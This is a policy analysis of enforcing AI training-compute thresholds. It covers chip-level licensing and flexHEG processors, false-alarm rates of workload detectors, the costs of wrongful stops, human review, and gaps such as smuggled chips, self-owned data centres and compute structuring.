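A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is meant to apply more detailed rules. It adds a second, smaller processor to each accelerator, or to a group of them, and seals everything in an enclosure that detects tampering. In the most secure design, all data entering or leaving the accelerator passes through this guarantee processor, which can examine the data, encrypt it so that only approved chips can read it, and block it if the work breaks a rule. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues' examples of rules include requiring a licence above a compute threshold and halting training if a model exceeds a set score on a test of dangerous abilities.

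Petrie and Aarne explain how these processors could count the operations used to produce a model. A scheduler can do this only by trusting the developer's account of which jobs belong together. Each guarantee processor keeps a list of the chips whose work has contributed to its data, with the number of operations each has performed. When a chip sends data, it sends the list too. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for any chip already listed.

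Listing a separate figure for each chip avoids double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only one running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The lists show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take about 30 megabytes, very little compared with the data the chips already exchange.

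This method counts compute by following the model's parameters, as the most workable version of the 10^26 rule would. When a developer saves a model and moves it elsewhere, a signed certificate records the count so far. A dishonest developer could discard the certificate and present the half-trained model as new data. To prevent this, the guarantee processor would accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had inspected it or it had existed for a set waiting period. If that period were three months, a developer that restarted this way each time it used up its 10^26 operations would need at least 30 months to reach 10^27. But a developer with freshly collected data would also have to wait or pay for an inspection.

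FlexHEG rules can change after the chip has been sold. The processor accepts an update only if enough designated parties have signed it, and it can block the accelerator if the owner fails to install a required update. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months, though this interval could be changed. Quarterly updates may be frequent enough to introduce a lower threshold, but they are far too slow to stop a 29-day run, so the processor would also need the shorter operating licences. Deciding who should approve updates is particularly difficult if the rules bind rival states.

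Petrie's off-switches spread a simple security check over thousands of places, while flexHEG concentrates a complicated one in a single processor. Ansari considers the single processor easier to protect physically but notes that it is a single point of failure. Its enclosure has to keep tools out while releasing the chip's heat, as much as 1,200 watts for an Nvidia B200, and technicians cannot easily open it to replace a failed part. The two designs could also be combined, with flexHEG's processor checking whether a workload complies and the off-switches making it hard to run the chip without that processor.

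### What has been built, and what it costs

The working prototype closest to chip-level refusal runs on a small test board. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a gate in front of a simple accelerator that multiplies matrices. The gate is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A separate computer approves each job by encrypting its complete instructions together with a serial number. The gate decrypts the instructions and passes them to the accelerator only if they are unaltered and the serial number is higher than all previous ones. Software on the board can reach the accelerator only through the gate.

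In El-Hadedy's test, the gate released all 21,000 approved multiplications needed to run a small language model 100 times. It blocked all 14,700 jobs that had been altered or sent a second time. The check added about 10 microseconds to each job, which slowed the two kinds of job tested by roughly 1.4% and 0.5%, since they typically took 0.7 and 2.1 milliseconds.

The gate checks each job as a whole because instructions from approved jobs can be combined into a job that nobody approved. El-Hadedy joined the first instructions of one approved job to the last instructions of another, in 11,000 ways. When a simulated gate checked each instruction separately, 8,000 of these combinations started an unapproved job. Similarly, an authority that approves matrix multiplications one at a time may approve every step of a training run that it would have refused as a whole, because training and inference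 both consist largely of these operations.

The prototype shows that a small circuit can reliably enforce permission for each job without changes to the accelerator's design. It is weaker evidence that this would work in a data centre. The gate does not examine the data that the accelerator multiplies, and El-Hadedy did not measure how long the authority takes to approve and deliver a job. The tests also excluded physical attacks and used one small accelerator at a time, rather than thousands of GPUs working on one job.

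Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes detailed power measurements, but it covers only the monitoring. They have also estimated how much arithmetic encrypting data, an important part of the system, would need compared with what an H100 can do. Encrypting the traffic that leaves the server would take about 0.5% of the chip's capacity, encrypting its fastest links to other chips about 3%, and encrypting everything it sends to memory about 11%. Dedicated circuits could reduce these figures. The estimates leave out the delay from routing all data through another processor, which Ansari calls an open engineering question. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers might tolerate 1 or 2% in extra costs for the whole system normally, and 5% if regulation required it.

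### When it could be ready

In April 2026, Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-step scale. Three of the steps are "near-term" (needs engineering but no fundamental research), "requires R&D" (plausible but has no working prototype) and "speculative" (only a concept).

| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Suspending accounts and limiting access | Currently deployable |
| Limiting cluster size with outside equipment | Near-term |
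| Licences that build on existing chip security | Near-term |
| Licences that resist determined attackers | Requires R&D |
| Embedded off-switches | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Requires R&D |
| Bandwidth limits built into chips | Speculative |

El-Hadedy's gate appeared seven months later, but it does not change these ratings much, because nobody has shown anything similar on a data-centre GPU.

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop this kind of hardware, which would then take about 4 more years to become sufficiently widespread. If the companies started in January 2027, controlled chips would become common sometime between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. Petrie and Aarne reach a similar range of 3.7 to 7.9 years using a different method. They allow 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, and 2.7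 to 3.9 years for newer chips to make the older ones useless for frontier development.

The second part of that estimate is optimistic for a rule with a fixed threshold. Older chips drop out of frontier development because the largest runs keep growing, but the chips still work. The 29-day example already uses a chip from 2022. Until such chips wear out, a rule with that threshold also needs a way to control hardware that wasn't designed to refuse workloads.

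### Chips already installed

Cloud providers can already control installed chips with their own software, which may be enough for a company that intends to obey the law. A law could also require operators to install licensing firmware. Only the manufacturer can sign such an update, so Nvidia or another chipmaker would have to cooperate. Rollback protection prevents an operator from returning to older firmware after installing the update, but it can't make the operator install it, so inspectors would have to ask for attestations of the version each chip is running. Firmware checks are also vulnerable to physical attack, for instance by disturbing the chip's voltage while it verifies a signature.

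Another option is to replace a part beside the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which carries data between servers and which operators can swap without changing the chip. A replacement card could count and encrypt that traffic, and limit how many servers can connect. Each server could still compute alone, but a frontier training run normally needs servers to exchange data. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security barrier between customers, which suggests the idea is practical. However, large providers would find it expensive to replace equipment they designed themselves.

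Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could develop a system based on such cards. If the system fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could follow in 2 to 4 years. In the meantime, seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use could reveal whether anyone had opened the servers. They would not stop a chip from working, so someone would have to notice the tampering and act on it.

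## How often would lawful work be stopped?

Schedulers, operating licences and guarded processors all carry out decisions made by a person or another system. If software makes those decisions from power readings or chip counters, it will sometimes stop lawful work. How often depends on the software's accuracy and on how rare violations are.

Take a hypothetical provider that runs 100,000 jobs a year, of which 10 break a safety rule. Its detector has the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured for their classifier of chip readings, so it recognises 98.9% of violations and wrongly flags 3.06% of lawful jobs. (Their classifier detects training. Nobody has built a detector of violations with these rates.)

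- 10 violations × 98.9% = about 10 correct flags
- 99,990 lawful jobs × 3.06% = about 3,060 false alarms
- 10 ÷ 3,070 = about 0.3% of flags correct

Only about one flag in 310 is correct. Lawful jobs outnumber violations by almost 10,000 to one, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them produces far more false flags than correct ones. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, 97.4% of the flags were correct, but the base rate (the share of cases that are what the classifier is looking for) was much higher because 867 of the 1,404 runs were training.

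The provider can get far fewer false alarms by testing only very large jobs. The 10^26 rule applies only to those jobs, and billing records are enough to find them. If there are 200 such jobs a year, the same detector gives about 6 false alarms. If one of the 200 breaks the rule, about one flag in seven is correct, and if 10 do, nearly two in three are. Testing all 100,000 jobs with as few false alarms would require a false-positive rate 500 times lower.

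This works only for rules about size. The 2023 executive order set its threshold for biological models at a thousandth of the general one, and a rule about how customers use finished models would cover even smaller jobs. Under rules like these, the provider has to test many more customers, nearly all of them innocent.

### Would the laboratory rates hold?

The 3.06% could be too low for a real data centre. Rahman and Tajdari's runs totalled about 65 hours, so the average run lasted less than three minutes. Of the 537 runs that were not training, 34 were of idle chips, which are presumably easy to recognise. Customers of a public cloud also run kinds of work that no researcher has tested.

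It could also be too high, because the paper reports 100% accuracy on new, undisguised workloads when the classifier had already seen that model of GPU. But even if none of the 537 runs had produced a false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 0.56%, or about 560 false alarms in 100,000 jobs. This figure comes from a common rule of thumb that after *n* tests without an error, the true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*, with 95% confidence.

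Long jobs give the detector more chances to be wrong. A 29-day run contains 83,520 windows of 30 seconds. If each window had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alarm, a scheduler that acted on the first one would stop a lawful job after about 16 minutes on average. Acting only when most of the windows in an hour are flagged would remove nearly all of these random errors. But a detector's errors are rarely random. A lawful program that looks like training in one window will probably look like training in the next, and may continue to for a month.

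Errors can also affect many customers at once. Suppose 2,000 customers serve their models with the same software, and an update gives it a rhythm similar to training. The detector could flag all of them in one afternoon, even though 2,000 false alarms in 100,000 jobs is below the average for the year. Moving to another provider would not help customers if that provider used the same detector.

A second test reduces false alarms if it makes different mistakes from the first. If two tests each wrongly flag 3.06% of lawful jobs, independently, only about 94 of the 99,990 lawful jobs will fail both. If they wrongly flag the same jobs, the second test removes none of the 3,060 false alarms. Two classifiers that read the same power trace are likely to share mistakes. Combining one of them with a different kind of evidence would be better, such as whether a customer that claims to run a public service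 has any users.

### The price of a wrongful stop

The rental price of $1.80 an hour used so far for an H100 dates from 2024, and many providers now charge much more. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed $5.191 in its US regions in August 2026, and Amazon announced a further increase of about 15% in the autumn, according to *Amazon-Aktie* (2026). Nebius, a smaller cloud company, has charged $4.50 since October (Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026)). Customers who reserve large clusters for months can get discounts, as Gopal and Jayaprakash, in *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*, note. At Nebius's listed price:

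- 100,000 H100s × 24 hours × $4.50 = $10.8 million a day

With 100,000 of the newer B300s, at Nebius's price of $9.50, the figure is $22.8 million.

Restarting a training run costs much less than waiting for somebody to review the stop. On a cluster of 100,000 chips at $4.50 a chip-hour, a five-day wait would cost $54 million. If the developer saves progress every hour, a stop without warning loses half an hour of work on average, worth $225,000. Reloading the model and checking the cluster might take another hour, or $450,000. Developers already deal with interruptions routinely. Meta's paper on Llama 3 describes 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours, mostly because of hardware faults. The cluster still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training.

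A developer may not be able to make up the days lost to a wrongful stop. AWS sells reserved blocks of accelerators for fixed dates and charges in advance. If a stop uses up five days of a 29-day reservation, the developer needs five more days at the end, when another customer may have booked the chips. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company's large blocks of capacity were mostly sold out through 2027, according to CNA's *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says* (2026). Customers of AWS and other providers also report trouble getting capacity on demand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). A law could make the provider extend the reservation after a wrongful stop, but in a full data centre the provider would have to take the chips from another customer.

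### When other people depend on the model

These figures cover only the developer's losses. If the provider blocks a model that is already in use, most of the harm may fall on people who have no contract with the provider and may not know it exists.

No provider has yet blocked a widely used model in this way, but an accident in July 2024 gives some idea of what could happen. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In a study in *JAMA Network Open* (2025), Jeffrey Tully and colleagues found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 American hospitals whose networks they could measure. Staff used some of the affected systems directly to care for patients.

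A blocked training run can resume from its last save, but blocking a model that a hospital uses can delay a patient's scan results, and that time can't be recovered. The harm depends on what the hospital uses the model for. If it only drafts letters, staff can write them by hand for a day, but if it decides which scans a doctor reads first, the hospital needs a replacement immediately. A copy of the same model at a second provider would protect the hospital from an ordinary outage but not from a block on the model itself, because every provider that follows the rule would block it too.

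A deployed model can also be doing harm at that moment, which an unfinished one usually can't. An hour's delay could matter a great deal with the worm-like system that Heim and colleagues have in mind. It would be sensible to prepare for both kinds of mistake before a model goes into service. The developer could name an older approved version for the provider to switch to if it had to block the new one. Hospitals might then get slightly worse answers for a few days instead of losing the service.

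### Responses short of termination

When AWS detects a fault in one of its largest servers, it notifies the customer but generally does not shut anything down, and the customer decides when to stop for repairs. This works because the customer also wants the fault repaired. A provider that suspects a violation cannot leave the timing to the customer, but it can still start with a milder step than a shutdown.

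The table shows what each response would mean for the run on 100,000 H100s.

| Response | Delay to a lawful run, per day of review | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Question the customer | None | Nothing yet; the run adds 3.5% of the threshold a day |
| Hold new capacity | None, unless the run needs more chips | Growth beyond the present cluster |
| Cut the job to a tenth of its chips | 0.9 days | Nine-tenths of the day's training |
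| Save and pause | One day, plus the restart | All further training at this provider |
| Terminate | Indefinite | All further training, and a quick return |

If the provider notices the run early, it should start by asking the developer about it. On day 10 the developer has done about 35% of the permitted operations, so allowing a day for an answer risks little. On day 28, the same delay would let a violator reach the threshold. Withholding new capacity is useful when a developer starts small and plans to expand. A developer kept to 20,000 chips would need 145 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is plenty of time for a review.

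Throttling a training run has little advantage over pausing it. Cutting the job to a tenth of its computing power prevents 90% of the training and wastes 90% of the money, unless the provider can rent out the idle chips. Throttling is more useful for a deployed model, because the provider and developer can reserve the remaining tenth for hospitals and other urgent users.

Saving and pausing a training run is the strongest response that a provider can reverse, apart from the lost time. But it leaves a dishonest developer with a partly trained model that it could move to another provider. Termination also releases the customer's chips, so a provider should wait until somebody has confirmed the violation. Even then, it should keep the customer's data until any appeal is over.

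Deleting data should never be automatic. In May 2024 Google Cloud deleted the private cloud of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, and more than 600,000 members lost online access to their accounts for about a week. According to Google, an employee had left a setting blank when creating the service a year earlier, so the software gave it a one-year term and deleted it without warning when the term ended. UniSuper had broken no rule, and nobody had decided to cut it off. A chip's operating licence could fail in much the same way if somebody entered the wrong expiry date, although the chip would stop working without destroying anything.

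The provider also needs to know what happens if the reviewer does not respond. Under British law, a bank that suspects a payment involves criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for consent to make it, and may go ahead if the agency does not refuse within seven working days. This protects customers from a slow agency, but seven working days last at least nine calendar days, in which the example run would complete 31% of the permitted operations. A deadline of one or two days would suit training better, provided the reviewer had staff available at weekends.

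### Moving the alarm threshold

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier estimates the probability that each job is training, and the operator chooses the probability that triggers an alarm. A higher alarm threshold (separate from the compute threshold) means fewer false alarms but more missed violations. Rahman and Tajdari expect regulators to choose a low alarm threshold and providers a high one.

They do not publish the full trade-off, but a textbook model can illustrate it. Suppose the detector's scores for lawful jobs and for violations form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to produce the published error rates. For 100,000 jobs with 10 violations, the averages would be:

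| False-positive rate | False alarms | Violations missed | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | fewer than 0.1 | 0.1% |
| 3.06% | 3,060 | 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1.4 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 3.3 | 40% |

In this model, most flags are false alarms even when the threshold for flagging is high enough to miss a third of the violations. Real scores seldom fit the model's curves, especially at the extremes, so the last two rows are the least reliable.

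The provider can set a different threshold for each type of response. A response does more good than harm when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the flag is right, *H* is the harm the response would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost to a lawful customer if it isn't. *C* is very small for a question, so asking one can be worthwhile even if only 0.3% of flags are right. If each of the 3,060 false alarms took an hour to clear up, two employees could handle them all in a year, but automatically pausing 3,060 lawful jobs would be very hard to defend.

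Among the 200 large jobs alone, one of which is a violation, a flag is about six times as likely to be wrong as right. A five-day pause that costs $54 million is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than about $330 million of expected harm when the flag is right. Reasonable people will disagree about whether it does, because most unapproved runs might do no harm, one could conceivably be catastrophic, and nobody has a reliable way to average the two. Shortening the review is a better way to reduce the cost, because a one-day pause is worthwhile if it prevents more than about $66 million of expected harm.

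### How often other automated systems are wrong

Banks have used software to look for suspicious payments for decades. In 2017, 19 institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and sent the government about 640,000 reports of suspicious activity, so roughly 4% of alerts led to a report. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to an inquiry from law enforcement. The institute wants lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank, so the true share of useful reports is probably higher. Even so, the share of alerts that led to a report is similar to the result of the base-rate calculation.

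Banks can tolerate so many false alarms because an alert usually doesn't affect the customer. An employee reviews it, and often the payment goes through without the customer hearing about it. Banks can also see who paid whom and how much, which is more than a cloud provider can learn from a power reading. Their experience supports using a weak detector to choose cases for review, but not letting the detector stop the work.

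Companies that scan for images of child sexual abuse have a more accurate tool. Many compare each image with known illegal ones, using hashes that still match after small changes to the picture, and some add classifiers to find new material. American companies send their reports to a national clearing house, which forwards them to police abroad. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 such reports in 2024 and considered 106,353 of them, about 52%, criminal under German law. Much of the remainder may reflect differences between American and German law rather than technical errors. An unapproved training run has no known original to compare it with, so a compute provider's rate would probably be lower than 52%.

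Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted music and video, provides the best figures on how often people object. It processed about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of these, or 0.51%, and won 67% of the disputes, or about 8.7 million (0.35% of all claims).

This 0.35% surely includes some valid claims and misses many mistaken ones, so it is not an error rate. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that a claim expires if the copyright owner does not answer a dispute within 30 days, and YouTube counts that as a win for the uploader even if the claim was valid. Many uploaders with a good case never complain, either because they do not know how or because one video is not worth the trouble. An AI company losing $10.8 million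 a day would complain at once, so a provider could expect to hear about nearly all of its mistakes.

Content ID is also a mild form of enforcement. In over 90% of cases, the copyright owner chooses to collect the advertising revenue and leave the video online. Google's *Learn about Content ID claims* says that a claim usually affects only the video, not the uploader's account. A compute provider could similarly act against one job and leave the customer's other jobs alone. But it has no equivalent to collecting the revenue and leaving the video online, because sharing the revenue from a dangerous model would not make the model safer.

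Cloud companies do not appear to publish how many accounts they suspend by mistake, so the available evidence is individual cases. In 2018 a company that monitored wind turbines and solar plants in eight countries wrote that Google's automated fraud checks had shut down its entire project without warning. Google said it would delete the project unless the company sent a picture of the credit card and the cardholder's identity document within three working days. Fraudsters open accounts by the thousand and disappear, so a provider has some reason to suspend an account before contacting its owner. But a company with 100,000 accelerators has a large contract and an account manager, so the provider can telephone it first.

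### What a human reviewer adds

A reviewer would have removed most of the mistakes described so far, but people also make mistakes when they look for something rare. In a 2005 experiment published in *Nature*, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled luggage X-rays. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. In the example with 100,000 jobs, only 0.3% of the flags are right, so a reviewer who cleared every flag without reading it would be correct 99.7% of the time, and it might be a long time before anyone noticed.

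Suppose a reviewer misses 30% of the violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. Of the 3,070 flags, the provider would stop 7 violations and 153 lawful jobs. If the provider screened only the 200 large jobs, the same reviewer would stop a lawful one about once every three years. Human review therefore works much better after billing records have ruled out the small jobs. With only six or seven flags a year, the reviewer would also have time to read the developer's plans and speak to its engineers.

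The reviewer needs evidence that the detector did not have. Someone who sees only the power trace and the detector's score of 97% has little reason to disagree with it. In 2021 Google's software flagged photographs that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son's infection for a doctor. *The New York Times* reported the following year that the police had investigated and found no crime, but that Google still refused to restore his account after reviewing the case. The photographs gave a moderator the same information they had given the software, and the important facts were in the medical consultation. For a compute provider, the customer's explanation, its training logs or an attestation from its chips could change the reviewer's mind, but this evidence may not help if the reviewer lacks the expertise to understand it.

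Who reviews a dispute also matters. On YouTube, the copyright owner that made the claim reviews the dispute first. In 2025, uploaders who appealed after a rejection won 75% of the time, although only the more determined ones would have appealed. Having people make the original claims does not guarantee accuracy either. In 2024, uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims and 0.54% of automated ones, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. People may have handled the harder cases, so this does not prove that the software was more accurate.

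The developer of a paused run will press the reviewer to release it quickly. But if the run later causes a disaster, people will know who approved the release, whereas few will hear about a lawful run that stayed paused for an extra week. A cautious reviewer will therefore tend to uphold the detector's flags. The provider can measure this tendency by adding invented cases to the queue, some violations and some lawful, and counting how often the reviewer gets each kind wrong. Airport security services similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images to keep staff alert.

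## Which developers and chips would it fail to reach?

A provider can stop work only on machines it controls, and only for customers it is willing to refuse. A large share of the world's AI computing doesn't meet both conditions, most obviously when a company is its own provider.

### Developers that own their data centres

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025. The totals are in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed as the chips in use. The last column compares each total with the 100,000 H100s in the 10^26 example.

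| Developer | H100-equivalents | Main owner of the chips | Share needed for the 29-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | Cloud companies | 6% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | Google, its parent | 6% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | Cloud companies | 8% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | Meta, its parent | 10% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | SpaceX, its parent | 16% |

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI together account for 52% of the leading developers' computing power. The estimates are rough (DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million), and Meta also rents some capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Still, for about half of the total, no separate company controls the developer's access to the chips.

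Google is the extreme case of a developer that supplies its own computing power. It holds around a quarter of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designs itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* Conditions that Nvidia attaches to its sales, such as the tracking software it now requires of some cloud companies, do not apply to those chips. Google also rents computing power to Anthropic, so if providers enforced the rules, it would police both itself and a competitor.

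An outside check could partly replace the missing separation. Ansari considers on-site inspection usable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a stricter arrangement for international agreements. Inspectors have constant access to the chips, cameras watch them, instruments outside the chips measure power and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work. If inspectors still cannot tell what some chips are doing, the operator switches those chips off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be technically sufficient, but they do not analyse legal and commercial obstacles.

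A national 10^26 rule could start before chips can check licences themselves. The developer's scheduler would require the agency's signature, as a cloud provider's would, and an independent auditor would have live access to the scheduler's records and to separate power readings. The auditor would need detailed records, because an unapproved run would take only 6% of DeepMind's chips for a month, and ordinary research use could easily vary by that much. The auditor could only report the run to the agency, which would then have to order the developer to stop. Until chips can check licences, a rule for developers with their own data centres would be closer to a reporting duty than to automated enforcement.

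### Smuggled chips and chips from other makers

Several independent kinds of evidence indicate that AI chips have been diverted, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of this (Transformer, *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents sent to China illegally by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock and slightly more than SpaceXAI was using.

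C4ADS (2026), a group that investigates illicit trade, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China. Customs records also suggest this. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

The number of these chips in one place matters for the 10^26 rule. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told Transformer that shipments range from a handful of chips to about 10,000. At the example's efficiency, 10,000 H100s would take 290 days to reach the threshold. Nobody has published good evidence on whether buyers have combined shipments into larger clusters.

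A cloud provider's scheduler has no effect on a smuggled chip. An operating licence would have an effect, because the licensing authority could decline to renew it, but the chips smuggled so far don't check for a licence.

A licensing scheme that covered every American chip design would still miss Huawei's, because no government outside China could make Huawei add the check. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, attribute 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to China, or about 6%. These figures are probably in H100-equivalents, and China's includes chips that Nvidia sold there legally. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom shipped Google chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. For now, a scheme limited to Nvidia would miss far more computing power by leaving out Google than by leaving out Huawei.

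### Foreign providers and small sites

In late 2025, *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 companies that rent out AI chips. A country's law binds only the providers within its jurisdiction, so a customer refused in one country can try another. The remote-access rule suggests how a chip-exporting country could extend its reach, by making exports of new chips conditional on how a foreign data centre treats its customers. It could add a safety condition in the same way. That would influence a provider that wants more American chips, but not one that already has enough or buys from Huawei.

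A site that nobody knows about is harder still to reach. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most data centres above 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, if nobody is hiding them. One image classifier found every site above that size in its sample but missed all four below it, where the cooling equipment looks much like that of an ordinary commercial building. The 10,000 figure rests on this one analysis. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with as many as 100,000 chips, though they think it would be difficult to conceal.

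Epoch AI has used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster could then contain no more than about a million chips, though this limit is not evidence that such a cluster exists.

Small sites matter more as training becomes more efficient. Today, 1,000 H100s would take about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, then by the end of 2028 the same chips could take about 320 days to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. Many sites of that size would look like ordinary buildings from above.

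### Work divided among providers

A developer could also avoid a threshold by splitting one training run among several accounts or companies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to keep each below the amount a bank must report. In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist (2026) argue that providers can detect it if they pool their records.

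Seferis and Fist propose that each provider check a job's total operations, its speed and the bandwidth between its servers. If all three are high, the provider treats the job as training, and if only one or two are, it marks the job as possible training. The limit on operations has to be well below the legal threshold to catch a training run split into smaller jobs. They suggest a limit of 10^24 operations for a legal threshold of 10^26, which is about what 1,000 H100s do in 29 days. Software then adds up a customer's consecutive jobs, and any that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. If the combined total or speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

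Two parts of the argument are strong. First, disguising a job can only add activity to the computing that training requires, so the totals stay high. Second, the parts of a divided run normally have to exchange updates. If two sites trained the trillion-parameter model from the discussion of bandwidth limits, each would send roughly 350 terabytes a day, even if they exchanged updates 500 times less often than usual.

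To pool their records, providers would have to verify their customers and all use the same identifier for each company and its subsidiaries, or the software would count one developer as several. They would also need to count operations and traffic in the same way. Seferis and Fist say that identifiers could replace legal names, and that providers already collect most of the data. They see the main obstacle as political, because the United States, the EU and China would all have to take part. Sending the records to a central body would probably be better than exchanging them directly, since cloud companies compete for the same customers and should not learn how much each customer buys elsewhere.

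Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can run frontier training. That is plausible for a whole run, but a provider with 1,000 chips could host a hundredth of a run. The more pieces a run is split into, the more of the 209 companies have to share records. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that many small pieces would be harder to detect.

Their method would also flag many lawful customers. They want the speed limit low enough that anyone under it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. For a model that takes 10^26 operations, a three-year minimum puts the limit at only about 2,600 H100s, which a company serving a popular model would often exceed. They accept the extra inspections because they expect few companies to be involved. Rahman and Tajdari argue that the whole approach depends on each provider recognising training on its own chips. Without a reliable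 classifier, the totals would still expose a large disguised training job, but inspectors would have to distinguish it from every large inference service.

Seferis and Fist cannot handle one case, training in which the separate parts hardly communicate. Developers already train models across several sites, which *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) calls distributed training. In decentralised training, volunteers contribute the hardware, so no single operator can switch the run off. According to work by Kryś and colleagues that Ansari cites, start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents this way. Training a model of that size, even on 17 trillion tokens of text, would take about 10^24 FLOP, or 1% of the threshold. It is unclear whether such methods can keep up with the largest runs.

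### What kind of evader the hardware has to withstand

Controls built into chips would close some of these gaps, but then the evader has the chip in its hands. Ansari distinguishes three classes of adversary:

- **Commercial companies** want to avoid fees, delay or reporting. They would mostly look for weaknesses in software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can in principle deal with them.
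- **Well-funded groups that are not states**, working where the authorities leave them alone, could also attack some chips physically.
- **States** have specialised laboratories that could probably defeat the protection on any individual chip. They might also insert a flaw during design or manufacture that affects every chip in a production run.

The security features on today's chips were designed to isolate cloud customers from one another. Ansari, citing a RAND report, writes that they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. He also doubts that the tiny security blocks in Petrie's off-switch design have room for the defences that payment cards use.

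Against companies and private groups, the hardware has to make evasion cost more than compliance. Complete protection against a state is unrealistic, so Ansari argues for tamper-evident hardware, which shows afterwards that someone has interfered with it. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs that a country has misused nuclear material but do not physically prevent it.

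This standard is sensible because a large training run needs thousands of chips, and a state would have to repeat the slow laboratory work of defeating a chip on each one. Suppose it altered 10,000 of the 100,000 chips at a declared site. If inspectors examined 30 chosen at random, and could always recognise an altered chip, they would have a 96% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9^30).

The calculation assumes that inspectors can get in before the training run ends and that somebody will act on what they find. It does not apply to smuggled chips or hidden sites, because nobody inspects them. A flaw inserted at the factory is also harder to find, because a flawed chip would look like all the others from the same batch.

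### Would customers leave strict providers?

If one provider enforces a safety rule and another does not, customers may move to the second, which is called displacement. No large provider has yet enforced such a rule alone, so the evidence for displacement is indirect.

The risk of a wrongful stop would give an honest developer little reason to move. At the 3.06% false-positive rate and $54 million cost of a five-day pause used earlier, the expected cost is about $1.7 million per run, or roughly 0.5% of the $313 million it costs to rent the cluster for 29 days. Having to wait for approval would be a stronger reason to leave, especially if a competitor could start two months sooner.

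Developers would have few other providers to move to, however. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Amazon's large blocks of capacity are mostly sold out through 2027, and few smaller companies could offer 100,000 linked chips at short notice. If the five largest owners applied the same rule, most developers of frontier models would have to stay with them. Developers who expected a refusal would have the most reason to leave, so a lax provider could attract the work the rule is meant to stop.

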